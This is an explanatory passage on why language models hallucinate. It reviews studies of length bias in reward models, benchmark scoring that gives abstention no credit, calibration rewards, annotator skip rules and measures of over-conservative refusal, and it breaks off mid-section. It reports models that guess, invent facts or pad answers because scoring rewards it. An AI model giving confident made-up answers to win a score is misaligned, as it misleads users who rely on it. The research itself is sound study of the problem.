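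Longer answers won only slightly more often than shorter ones in the training comparisons, yet the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Training had amplified a slight preference in the data, as also happened with hedges. Balancing the data by length removed the correlation but reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. Another method reduced the correlation to 0.35, with an accuracy of 62.5%.

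These experiments show a strong pressure toward length in 2023, but reward models and raters may have changed since then. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness scores fell from 0.26 in *HelpSteer* to 0.06 in *HelpSteer2*, although the two datasets also used different kinds of prompts. Singhal and colleagues didn't check whether the longer answers contained more false claims.

### Detailed answers and false claims

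In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) counted false claims. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, now an old model, on 3,200 human-written answers from OpenAssistant. The model then scored its own answers to further prompts on how well they followed instructions, and the researchers paired the best and worst for direct preference optimization (DPO). No human raters took part in this second stage, so any preference for detail came from the model's scoring.

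DPO lengthened the average biography from 1,221 to 1,494 characters. The table gives the average number of true and false claims per answer on three sets of factual prompts. Its last column shows factuality-aware training, the alternative that Lin and colleagues developed.

| Prompts | Supervised fine-tuning: true / false | After ordinary DPO: true / false | After factuality-aware training: true / false |
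|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 21.1 / 26.8 | 24.6 / 35.0 | 25.9 / 28.5 |
| Factual prompts from AlpacaEval | 16.7 / 29.0 | 22.9 / 34.6 | 24.1 / 25.5 |
| FAVA, a mixed set | 21.2 / 25.8 | 28.1 / 26.8 | 29.0 / 22.2 |

Ordinary DPO added 8.2 false claims and 3.5 true ones to the average biography. On FAVA, it added 1.0 false claim and 6.9 true ones. The added detail was much less accurate in the biographies than on FAVA, as one would expect if the model has fewer reliable facts about obscure people.

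Supervised fine-tuning on the human-written answers had already increased false claims more than DPO did. The pretrained model, given five sample biographies and no fine-tuning, made 13.5 false claims per biography, half as many as after supervised fine-tuning. LAION's request for concise replies did not prevent this increase.

Lin and colleagues attribute the inaccuracy partly to training on facts the model didn't know. In a smaller experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on biographies written with the help of a search tool, which were more accurate than the model's own. The resulting model was 35.7% accurate, compared with 37.9% for one fine-tuned on its own biographies. This agrees with Schulman's argument about true but unfamiliar answers.

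Factuality-aware training changed both fine-tuning and DPO. For factual prompts, the researchers replaced the human-written answers with ones from the pretrained model, so that fine-tuning introduced fewer unfamiliar facts. During DPO, they added pairs in which the winning answer had the larger share of claims supported by retrieved text. They dropped any of these pairs whose answers differed too much in how well they followed instructions.

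On all three sets, the resulting model made fewer false claims than the one trained with ordinary DPO, and slightly more true ones. Its answers were about as helpful, winning 51.2% of comparisons with the other model's. It still gave a detailed account of the well-known actor Ji Sung, but a relatively short one of the lesser-known Marianne McAndrew. The models in Kang and colleagues' long-form experiments gave similarly vague answers about unfamiliar subjects.

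Lin and colleagues also had to turn off the length penalty in FActScore, a tool that calculates the share of claims that are true. FActScore normally penalizes answers with fewer than ten facts because they may lack detail. Without the penalty, the five-fact answer about the library scores 95% and the answer with fifteen uncertain facts scores 69%. A penalty that cut the shorter answer's score by more than about 28% would reverse their order.

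### Length-controlled scoring

Developers can also correct for length when they compare finished models. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, has a version of GPT-4 choose between a model's answers to 805 prompts and a reference model's. This judge tends to favor long answers, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates how often each model would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's.

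They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices. In simplified notation, the model's chance of winning is

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = m + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta n}{s}\right) + d$$

Here $m$ measures the model's overall quality, $d$ adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt, and $\Delta n$ is the difference in length between the two answers. Dividing by $s$, the standard deviation of those differences, puts them on a common scale, and $\phi$ measures how strongly the judge responds to them. The tanh function levels off, so each additional word matters less. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate.

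Suppose $m = -0.4$, $\phi = 1$ and $d = 0$, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is then 0.76, which makes $z$ equal to 0.36 and the win rate 59%. Without the length term, $z$ is −0.4 and the win rate falls to 40%.

Dubois and colleagues told several models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible, to see whether a model could still gain by writing more.

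| Model | Original win rate, concise to detailed | Length-controlled win rate, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |

The correction removed nearly all of Mixtral's gain from writing more and most of GPT-4 Turbo's, but Claude 2.1 still gained 12.1 points, down from 15.2. Some of the remaining gain may reflect answers that were better with more detail. The correction also raised the rankings' correlation with people's votes on LMArena from 0.94 to 0.98. However, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) showed that the corrected score of a version of Llama 3 8B could still vary between 23% and 29% depending on how long it was told to write.

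Length control reduces the reward for writing more, but it doesn't measure accuracy. If two answers about the Marlow Creek library are equally long, a judge may still prefer the one with more invented detail. The correction also affects only the benchmark score, unless developers use that score to choose between models or build a similar correction into their reward model.

The length correction may not give a model much credit for short, honest answers either. Dubois and colleagues worried that developers could cut off answers to prompts their model handled badly, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length and raise the corrected score. To prevent this, they limited how much the length term could explain, and the regression now attributes such losses to the model's quality first. A model that writes "I don't know" where it lacks the facts also loses with short answers, so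 the safeguard would probably count those losses against it too.

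## Scoring that treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer

Even without human raters, a model can learn to guess if the answer key gives "I don't know" the same zero as a mistake. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist largely because of such scoring, even though developers already have techniques that reduce them. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked for OpenAI.

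In November 2025, three chatbots were asked what PGGB stands for. Claude named a closed-end investment fund, DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and ChatGPT gave an answer about Gaussian gradients. The intended answer was the Production Guild of Great Britain. None said it didn't know or asked for context.

### Facts that appear only once

Pretraining produces errors even if the training text contains no false statements and plenty of admissions of ignorance. To show this, Kalai and colleagues compare writing answers with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Half of the statements come from the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can do the sorting, because one can call a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed cutoff. A model that sorts badly must also write errors:

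$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of statements it sorts wrongly. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and invalid statements. For one person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. A model that has never seen the birthday can sort the dates little better than chance, so its sorting error is about 0.5 and nearly every date it writes will be wrong.

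The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model's output departs from the training text. A model that answers everything with "I don't know" makes no errors, but its $\delta$ is large because that answer is rare in ordinary text. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ toward zero, so a pretrained model can't avoid these errors while imitating its training text well. Kalai and colleagues call a small $\delta$ a weak form of calibration, and they expect that a finished assistant that doesn't hallucinate won't be calibrated in this sense.

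Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how many facts are too rare to learn by counting the items that appear exactly once in a sample. Suppose a text contains ten statements of birthdays, five about one celebrity, three about another, and one each about two private citizens. Two of the ten statements are about people who appear only once, so Turing's method estimates that 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people the text never mentioned. The model can only guess those dates, which explains the 20% in Kalai and colleagues' birthday example.

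Models also make errors about facts that aren't rare. They have often invented titles of books and articles, even though real titles usually appear many times in training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database would. Other errors occur because a model can't represent the right pattern. Older language models that looked at only the two preceding words had to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" the same way, so they got "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time.

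All of this happens before annotators write demonstrations or compare answers. They may therefore strengthen or weaken a model's habit of guessing, but the habit can form without them.

### Benchmarks that favor guessing

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing beats abstaining on any test that marks each answer 1 or 0 and gives abstentions 0, whatever a model believes about the correct answer. They examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in June 2025 to see how common such scoring is. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know." These nine included multiple-choice exams such as MMLU-Pro, math competitions, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions.

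The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score below an answer containing made-up facts. If people did the grading, this rubric would be an annotation guideline that penalizes abstention.

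Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, based on the confidence that models state after answering. Kalai and colleagues don't consider this a substitute for crediting abstention, because a model that always answered wrongly and stated 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but would still hallucinate.

The survey covers only the benchmarks that get the most attention. HELM, the framework behind one of the leaderboards, has hundreds of tests, and some accept "I don't know" as the right answer. In one, two people flee the scene of a bombing, and the question is which of them probably planted the bomb.

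The survey is good evidence that developers have an incentive to favor models that guess, but it doesn't measure how strongly they respond to that incentive. OpenAI's blog post about the preprint says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations.

### Two models with similar accuracy

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

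| SimpleQA result | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each error loses $L$ points, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher when $22 - 26L > 24 - 75L$, or $L > 0.04$, so a penalty of a twentieth of a point would reverse the ranking.

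For the *Nature* paper, the researchers reran both models with and without an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit and that the model should make its best guess if unsure.

| Model | Told to guess | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | No | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | No | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

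When both models were told that a wrong answer would score no worse than an abstention, GPT-5-mini was the more accurate of the two. Without that instruction, it had also abstained mostly on questions it was likely to get wrong, and 43% of the answers it gave were right. With the instruction, it answered another 61.7% of the questions but gained only 5.8 points of accuracy, so roughly 9% of the extra answers were right.

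The comparison shows that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they guess. It doesn't show that accuracy scoring made o4-mini guess, because the two models differ in many other ways. It is also weak evidence against the idea that leaderboards dictate behavior, since OpenAI released a model that abstained on half of the questions while most leaderboards still gave no credit for abstaining.

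### Stating the penalty in the question

The *Nature* paper calls a question that states its own scoring an "open rubric" question. The rubric can offer partial credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Credit of 0.75 points for "I don't know" creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 points.

They tested the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question either normally or with a consistency check, in which it answered twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood, and if not, the reply became "I don't know."

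In the table, "unstated" means the question didn't mention the scoring. A penalty of 0 makes the score equal to accuracy, and a penalty of 1 subtracts a point for each error.

| Model | Consistency check | Unstated, penalty 0 | Unstated, penalty 1 | Stated, penalty 0 | Stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
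| GPT-5 | No | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | No | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

When the question did not state the scoring, the check lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, even though it reduced errors. A developer who wanted to rank higher on an accuracy leaderboard would have left the check out. When the question stated the scoring, the models using the check did better under both penalties.

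The improvement at a stated penalty of 0 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers changed the procedure there. Since abstaining could no longer improve the score, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. Picking the better answer might also have raised accuracy with the scoring unstated. The open rubric adds a way to determine which procedure to use.

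The models also took too little notice of large penalties. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything. If $r$ is the share of right answers and $w$ the share of wrong ones, a negative score at a penalty of 3 means that $r - 3w < 0$, and therefore

$$\frac{r}{r+w} < 0.75$$

Under the instructions, answering was worthwhile only when a model was more than 75% confident, yet fewer than 75% of the answers were right. When a penalty of 9 raised that threshold to 90%, fewer than 90% were right. The instructions did have an effect, since the models abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one, but they still abstained far too little.

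Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to abstain when the prompt includes a rubric and still invent a year for the Marlow Creek library when nobody mentions scoring. The rubrics also sort replies only into right, wrong and abstaining, so a hedge such as "I would guess 1911" gets no separate credit. The experiment changed only the prompts, so it doesn't show what training on open rubrics would do.

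### Reinforcement learning with an answer key

Kang and colleagues trained small models with rewards based on an answer key, and the models guessed or abstained depending on the reward for "I don't know". Training for math and other reasoning tasks often works in a similar way, because a program can check the final answer.

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) studied how such training affects models' refusal rates in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They tested models on three sets of unanswerable questions, two of them math problems. An invented example is "Ana buys some apples and eats three. How many are left?" After ordinary reinforcement learning, most of the models refused fewer than 10% of these questions, and some refused about 1%.

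They then replaced 10% of the training problems with synthetic unanswerable ones. Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate on a set of unanswerable problems written by people rose from 1% to 81%. Refusals also rose on questions outside math, and accuracy on answerable problems generally fell only modestly.

Blanket refusal can't explain this result. If 10% of the problems have no answer, a model that always refuses averages a reward of 0.10 per problem. A model that always answers averages 0.9 times its accuracy on the answerable problems, which is higher if that accuracy exceeds 11%. Refusing increases the reward only if the model can tell which problems lack an answer. The remedy thus resembles SQuAD 2.0, except that the model learned from rewards instead of labeled spans.

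However, a careful reader can see that no one can answer the apple problem because a number is missing. The Marlow Creek question has an answer, and nothing in its wording shows that the model lacks it. Song and colleagues' results are strong evidence that the choice of training problems affects refusal, but weaker evidence that the same remedy would stop a model from inventing dates.

Reasoning models from several developers show a similar weakness. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details and outdated information. Fine-tuning for reasoning reduced the models' ability to abstain by 24% on average. The decline also appeared in math and science, the subjects developers train reasoning models on most directly. Using a larger model helped little.

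Models that answer when they should abstain may have the information they need but fail to act on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, but often don't say so in their answers. One would expect this from training that rewards answers and never abstention, although other parts of reasoning training could have the same effect.

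### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another remedy changes the reward itself. In RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, a model gives an answer along with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Researchers at MIT designed the method. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term, known as the Brier score, is a penalty for misstating confidence. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns $1 - 0.01 = 0.99$, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns $-0.81$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

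$$p\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr) - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2$$

This is highest when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right.

| Chance of being right | States 0.3 | States 0.6 | States 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.00 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

When the model's confidence is accurate, its average reward is $p^2$. Because this grows with $p$, the model still gets the highest average reward by picking the answer most likely to be right. The MIT researchers report that the method improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

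But RLCR doesn't reward abstaining. A guess with a 1% chance of being right, labeled with 1% confidence, still earns slightly more than zero on average. Someone has to decide when an answer's confidence is too low for it to be worth showing, and Kalai and colleagues worry that users may disregard a low confidence score.

Behavioral calibration, a method from December 2025, puts that decision into the model's behavior. The model should answer when its confidence is above a given threshold and abstain when it is below. The two approaches are closer than they look. Suppose a model answers whenever $q$ exceeds a threshold $t$, that every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and that abstaining earns $t$, as in an open rubric. Its average score is

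$$\int_0^q p\,dt + \int_q^1 t\,dt = pq + \frac{1-q^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\bigl(2pq - q^2\bigr)$$

That is half of RLCR's average reward plus a constant. Rewarding sensible abstention at every threshold therefore gives the model the same incentive as rewarding accurate confidence.

Both remedies depend on knowing which answers are right, so they suit questions with an answer key. A developer can't apply them directly to an essay or a piece of advice.

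### How often current models guess

The best current figures come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced its benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in areas including law, health and software engineering. The firm revised the questions in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

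$$H = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, when it doesn't answer correctly. By the same formula, the rate on SimpleQA was 99% for o4-mini and 33% for GPT-5-thinking-mini.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) puts the rate at 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (mid-November 2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The firm's results page also lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% with medium instead of high reasoning effort.

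A model with a high hallucination rate can still give few wrong answers if it is very knowledgeable, because it has few questions left to get wrong. The table combines the firm's hallucination rates with its accuracy figures and its net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The shares of wrong and missing answers are calculated from these figures, as are Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate and Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy. The calculated values are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

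| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.2 guesses far more readily than Gemini 4 Carbon but also answers more questions correctly. With the net score's penalty of 1 point per error, Fable 5.2 scores higher. A penalty of about 3 points might suit medical or legal questions better, and it would put Carbon ahead. Carbon already beats Claude Opus 5.5 on the net score despite answering fewer questions correctly.

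Major leaderboards have begun to penalize wrong guesses, but they give the penalty little weight. In the fifth version of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on these questions and 5% to not hallucinating. Most of the rest depends on completing tasks in coding, science and office work. On the science test, for example, an agent's work must pass every check to earn credit.

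The ratio can also rise when a model gets more questions right. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and leaves 9 unanswered. If it turns one of those 9 into a right answer, its accuracy rises by 1 point, but its hallucination rate rises from 12 in 21 (57%) to 12 in 20 (60%). If the Index subtracts that rate from 100%, as the label "non-hallucination" suggests, the gain in accuracy adds 0.10 points and the higher rate takes away 0.14, so the model's score falls by about 0.04 points. A fixed penalty per error doesn't have this flaw.

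### Answer keys or annotators?

Scoring against answer keys can explain several results without any influence from annotators. Song and colleagues brought refusals back by changing only the training problems, while Kang and colleagues changed only the points awarded. The weakness of reasoning models also fits this explanation, since their developers rely heavily on answers that a program can check. For short factual questions and math, the evidence is stronger than for any of the human guidelines because it includes experiments that changed the reward and then measured abstention.

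Leaderboards are a weaker explanation than rewards. Leading developers compete on many of the same benchmarks, yet their models' hallucination rates range from 4% to 59%. If shared leaderboards determined these rates, they should be closer together. Google evidently was able to release models that rarely guess, and Gemini 4 Carbon even led the Intelligence Index for a time. Developers seem to have a good deal of freedom, but they don't publish enough about their rewards to show how they used it.

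Scoring against an answer key is an especially weak explanation for how models word their answers. If the key says "1911", a program checking for the date gives full marks to both "It opened in 1911" and "I think it opened in 1911, but I'm not sure." Zhou and colleagues, and later Fein and colleagues, found that reward models do score unhedged answers higher. Leng and colleagues showed that correcting a reward model's bias toward confidence makes the resulting chatbot better calibrated. After reinforcement learning that used human rankings and no answer key, InstructGPT also made things up more often than the supervised model did, although the rankings may not have been the cause.

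The two explanations also overlap, because the people who write the answer keys decide that every question in a test will have an answer and that "I don't know" will earn nothing. A guideline that requires whoever writes the Marlow Creek question to supply a year restricts the model's abstention just as an instruction to raters would, and SQuAD's crowdworkers worked under such a requirement. Scoring is easier to fix, because a developer can change the points for "I don't know" in one line of a scoring program, while raters who find a confident answer more convincing will still prefer it after the rubric changes.

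## Protocols that allow people and models to decline

When annotators are allowed to skip questions, how often they do so depends partly on their incentives. Those who are paid for each answer have a reason to guess instead of skipping, and those who lose nothing by skipping may pass over questions they could have answered.

Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment rule that makes skipping a question worthwhile only for workers who are unsure of the answer. The employer chooses $T$, the confidence above which workers should answer, then hides a few check questions with known answers among the others and bases a bonus on them. A right answer to a check question multiplies the bonus by $1/T$, a wrong answer reduces it to zero, and skipping the question leaves it unchanged.

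If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it multiplies the average bonus by

$$p \cdot \frac{1}{T} + (1-p) \cdot 0 = \frac{p}{T}$$

Skipping a question leaves the bonus unchanged, so answering raises the expected bonus only when $p > T$. Workers can't tell which questions are the checks, so this applies to every question.

In one of Shah and Zhou's examples, $T$ is 0.5, there are three check questions, and the bonus starts at 10 cents. Each right answer doubles it, up to 80 cents. The table shows the choices of a hypothetical worker who is 90% sure of the first answer, 60% sure of the second and 30% sure of the third.

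| Questions answered | Chance of keeping the bonus | Bonus if kept | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 cents | 10.0 cents |
| First | 90% | 20 cents | 18.0 cents |
| First and second | 54% | 40 cents | 21.6 cents |
| All three | 16% | 80 cents | 13.0 cents |

The worker earns the most on average by skipping only the third question. But answering two questions carries a 46% risk of losing the whole bonus, so a cautious worker might skip the second as well. Shah and Zhou assume that workers complete so many small tasks that they care only about their average earnings.

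An employer could set the same threshold by adding points, with 1 for a right answer, $T$ for a skip and 0 for a wrong answer, but that scheme pays more to people who make no effort. With a maximum of 80 cents, someone who guesses at random on yes-or-no questions earns 40 cents on average if the points are added, but only 10 cents if the bonus is multiplied. Shah and Zhou prove that their multiplicative rule is the only one that sets the right threshold and also pays the minimum to anyone who gets every check question they attempt wrong.

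Shah and Zhou tested the rule in nine tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, including recognizing the Golden Gate Bridge, transcribing license plates and identifying dog breeds. In each task, 35 workers had no skip option and earned a fixed amount for each right answer to a check question, while another 35 could skip questions under the new rule. The workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they answered, at a similar or lower total cost. In the five multiple-choice tasks, Shah and Zhou also combined the answers of 3 to 11 workers by majority vote. Allowing skips usually reduced the errors that remained after the vote, often by half or more.

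The two groups differed in both the skip option and the payment, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the skip option. Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary because workers encountered the rule only briefly and for small sums.

A third group of workers could also say how sure they were. In the bridge task, workers who were "absolutely sure" had their bonus multiplied by 1.5 if they were right and lost it if they were wrong. For "moderately sure" workers, the multipliers were 1.4 and 0.5. If $p$ is the probability of being right, "moderately sure" has a higher expected bonus than skipping when $1.4p + 0.5(1-p) > 1$, or $p > 0.56$, and "absolutely sure" becomes the best choice above 0.83. Workers who were only fairly confident therefore had a reason to choose "moderately sure". As intended, answers marked with higher confidence were right more often.

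The method needs questions with known answers, so it would be better suited to annotators who check the date a library opened than to raters who compare two essays.

### "Don't know" in surveys

People can say "don't know" to avoid effort as well as to admit ignorance. When people settle for an easy, acceptable response, survey researchers call it satisficing. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) examined this in nine experiments from three household surveys. A "no opinion" option appealed most to the respondents with the least education. It reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality, and many survey organizations now leave it out.

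In an online experiment, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024, *Estimating public opinion from surveys*) asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported eight policies. Everyone could skip a question, but only half also saw a "don't know" option. Those who saw it chose it or skipped 15% of the time, while the others skipped 10 of 19,240 questions, or 0.05%.

Permission to skip may have very little effect unless the screen also offers a visible way to express doubt. If annotators behave like survey respondents, a guideline that allows skipping could produce nearly the same data as one that forbids it. But paid annotators see many more questions than survey respondents, and skipping a difficult prompt can save them much more time.

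Respondents without the "don't know" option were less confident in their answers, especially about the estate tax, where 38.5% of those who had the option used it. Among the respondents who knew least about politics, those without the option were almost evenly divided on whether to keep the tax, while only 39% of those who had the option and gave an opinion wanted to keep it. One would expect this difference if people without an opinion had been choosing at random.

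Random choices harm a reward model less than choices that lean the same way. Removing the option changed overall support across all eight policies by about 1 percentage point on average, which was not statistically significant. On three of the policies, though, the least informed respondents' answers did not look like random guesses. The survey also randomized the order of the choices and had no equivalent of a confident-sounding answer, so its results don't rule out that raters lean toward such answers when they have to choose.

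Elkjær and Wlezien cite other research in which "don't know" answers to factual questions mostly reflected a real lack of knowledge. That supports letting annotators answer "don't know" when they check facts, although some will still do so to save effort.

### Questions that everyone skips

Even when workers skip questions honestly, skipping changes which questions end up in a dataset. Shah and Zhou point out that labels are not missing at random, because workers skip difficult questions more often.

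Suppose a dataset has 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones, and three annotators see each question. Each annotator answers an easy question with a probability of 90% and a hard one with a probability of 10%. The chance that all three skip is

$$0.1^3 = 0.001 \quad\text{for an easy question,}\qquad 0.9^3 = 0.729 \quad\text{for a hard one}$$

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Hard questions' share |
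|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to annotators | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| At least one label | 799 | 54 | 6% |

Few of the labeled questions in the training data would be hard, and most of the hard ones would have only one label, possibly from an annotator who wrongly felt sure. Such a dataset could have a low error rate and still teach a model little about obscure subjects.

Shah and Zhou suggest using the pattern of skips to find difficult questions, which the employer can send to an expert or to more workers. The Gemini contractor who wanted to pass tasks to "someone better" had this in mind. An employer can also keep the skip as a label, much as Natural Questions recorded "no answer", but that label describes the annotators' knowledge, not the model's.

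### Comparing versions of a guideline

No published experiment appears to have trained one model on data from annotators who could abstain and another on data from annotators who could not, with everything else the same. The closest is *Annotation Sensitivity*, whose five versions of a labeling task all lacked an "unsure" option.

The researchers randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of the annotation task, which all covered the same 3,000 tweets. One version put the questions about hate speech and offensive language on a single screen. Two showed the questions on separate screens, in opposite orders. In the last two, annotators answered one question for all of their tweets before starting the other.

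Annotators marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech in the single-screen version and 33.5% in the version that first asked about hate speech for every tweet. The share they marked as offensive ranged from 51.6% to 59.0%.

The researchers then trained BERT ten times on the labels from each version and tested it on labels from all five. Average accuracy, with both classes weighted equally, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. Models trained and tested on labels from the same version had no clear advantage. Task design thus affected the models, but much less than it affected some of the labels.

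A similar comparison could test abstention by adding an "unsure" option to one of two versions. This would be affordable, since each version in the earlier comparison had about 180 annotators. Researchers would still need to confirm the results with a chat model, because BERT only assigned labels to tweets and had no way to express doubt.

### Llama 3's knowledge check

When annotators don't know what a model knows, developers can test the model itself. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta did this for its open-weight models, on the principle that post-training should align a model to "know what it knows" instead of adding facts.

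Suppose the pretraining text includes an old newspaper article saying that the public library in Marlow Creek opened in 1924. The procedure would work as follows:

1. Meta takes the passage from the pretraining text.
2. Llama 3 writes a factual question about it, such as "When did the public library in Marlow Creek open?"
3. Llama 3 answers the question several times.
4. Llama 3 compares each answer with the passage and scores whether it is correct.
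5. Llama 3 also scores whether each answer is informative.
6. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal to use as the training example.

The model would learn to decline if it answered 1911, 1908 and 1930, but not if it gave the correct date, 1924, even once, because every answer must be wrong. This makes the rule closer to the stricter ones in the relabeling experiments than to R-Tuning's, which uses a single attempt. The informativeness score separates a made-up date from "I don't know", which also fails to match the passage but needs no correction.

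Using Llama 3 as writer, test taker and judge is less circular than it sounds, because the judge is given the passage and only has to compare two dates, while the test taker has to recall the date. The procedure can therefore find facts that appeared in the training text but that the model didn't retain, which a human annotator couldn't identify.

The check can still fail when the passage is wrong. If an article misprinted the date as 1942 and the model had learned the true date elsewhere, the judge would mark every correct answer as an error and the model would learn to decline. Meta acknowledges that pretraining data contains errors and contradictions, so it also collected a small set of labeled data on sensitive topics where false or conflicting statements are common.

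Every question comes from text the model has seen, so the procedure never directly tests a fact missing from that text. The model has to generalize from facts it failed to retain to facts it never encountered. Kang and colleagues' smaller experiments suggest that this can happen, but Meta's description of the procedure gives no measurement of its effect on false answers or unnecessary refusals.

### Measuring over-caution

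Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, measured both. They asked a model the same questions before and after training it to decline, and defined two scores:

$$\text{prudence} = \frac{\text{refusals among questions it got right neither before nor after}}{\text{all questions it got right neither before nor after}}$$

$$\text{over-conservativeness} = \frac{\text{refusals among questions it got right before}}{\text{all questions it got right before}}$$

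A model that never declines scores 0 on both measures, and one that always declines scores 1 on both. A good model scores high on the first and low on the second.

"Alignment for Honesty" had the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model answer 8,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each, then trained it on those questions. The simplest method, Absolute, labeled a question "I don't know" only if all ten answers were wrong. Confidence-Verb used the same rule but added a phrase such as "I'm absolutely certain" to the answers of the remaining questions, depending on how many attempts had been right. Multisample used all ten attempts as separate training examples and replaced each wrong one with "I don't know." For comparison, the researchers also told the original model that it could decline.

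The original model got 73.7% of the test questions right and never declined. The last two columns of the table are calculated from that figure and the two scores.

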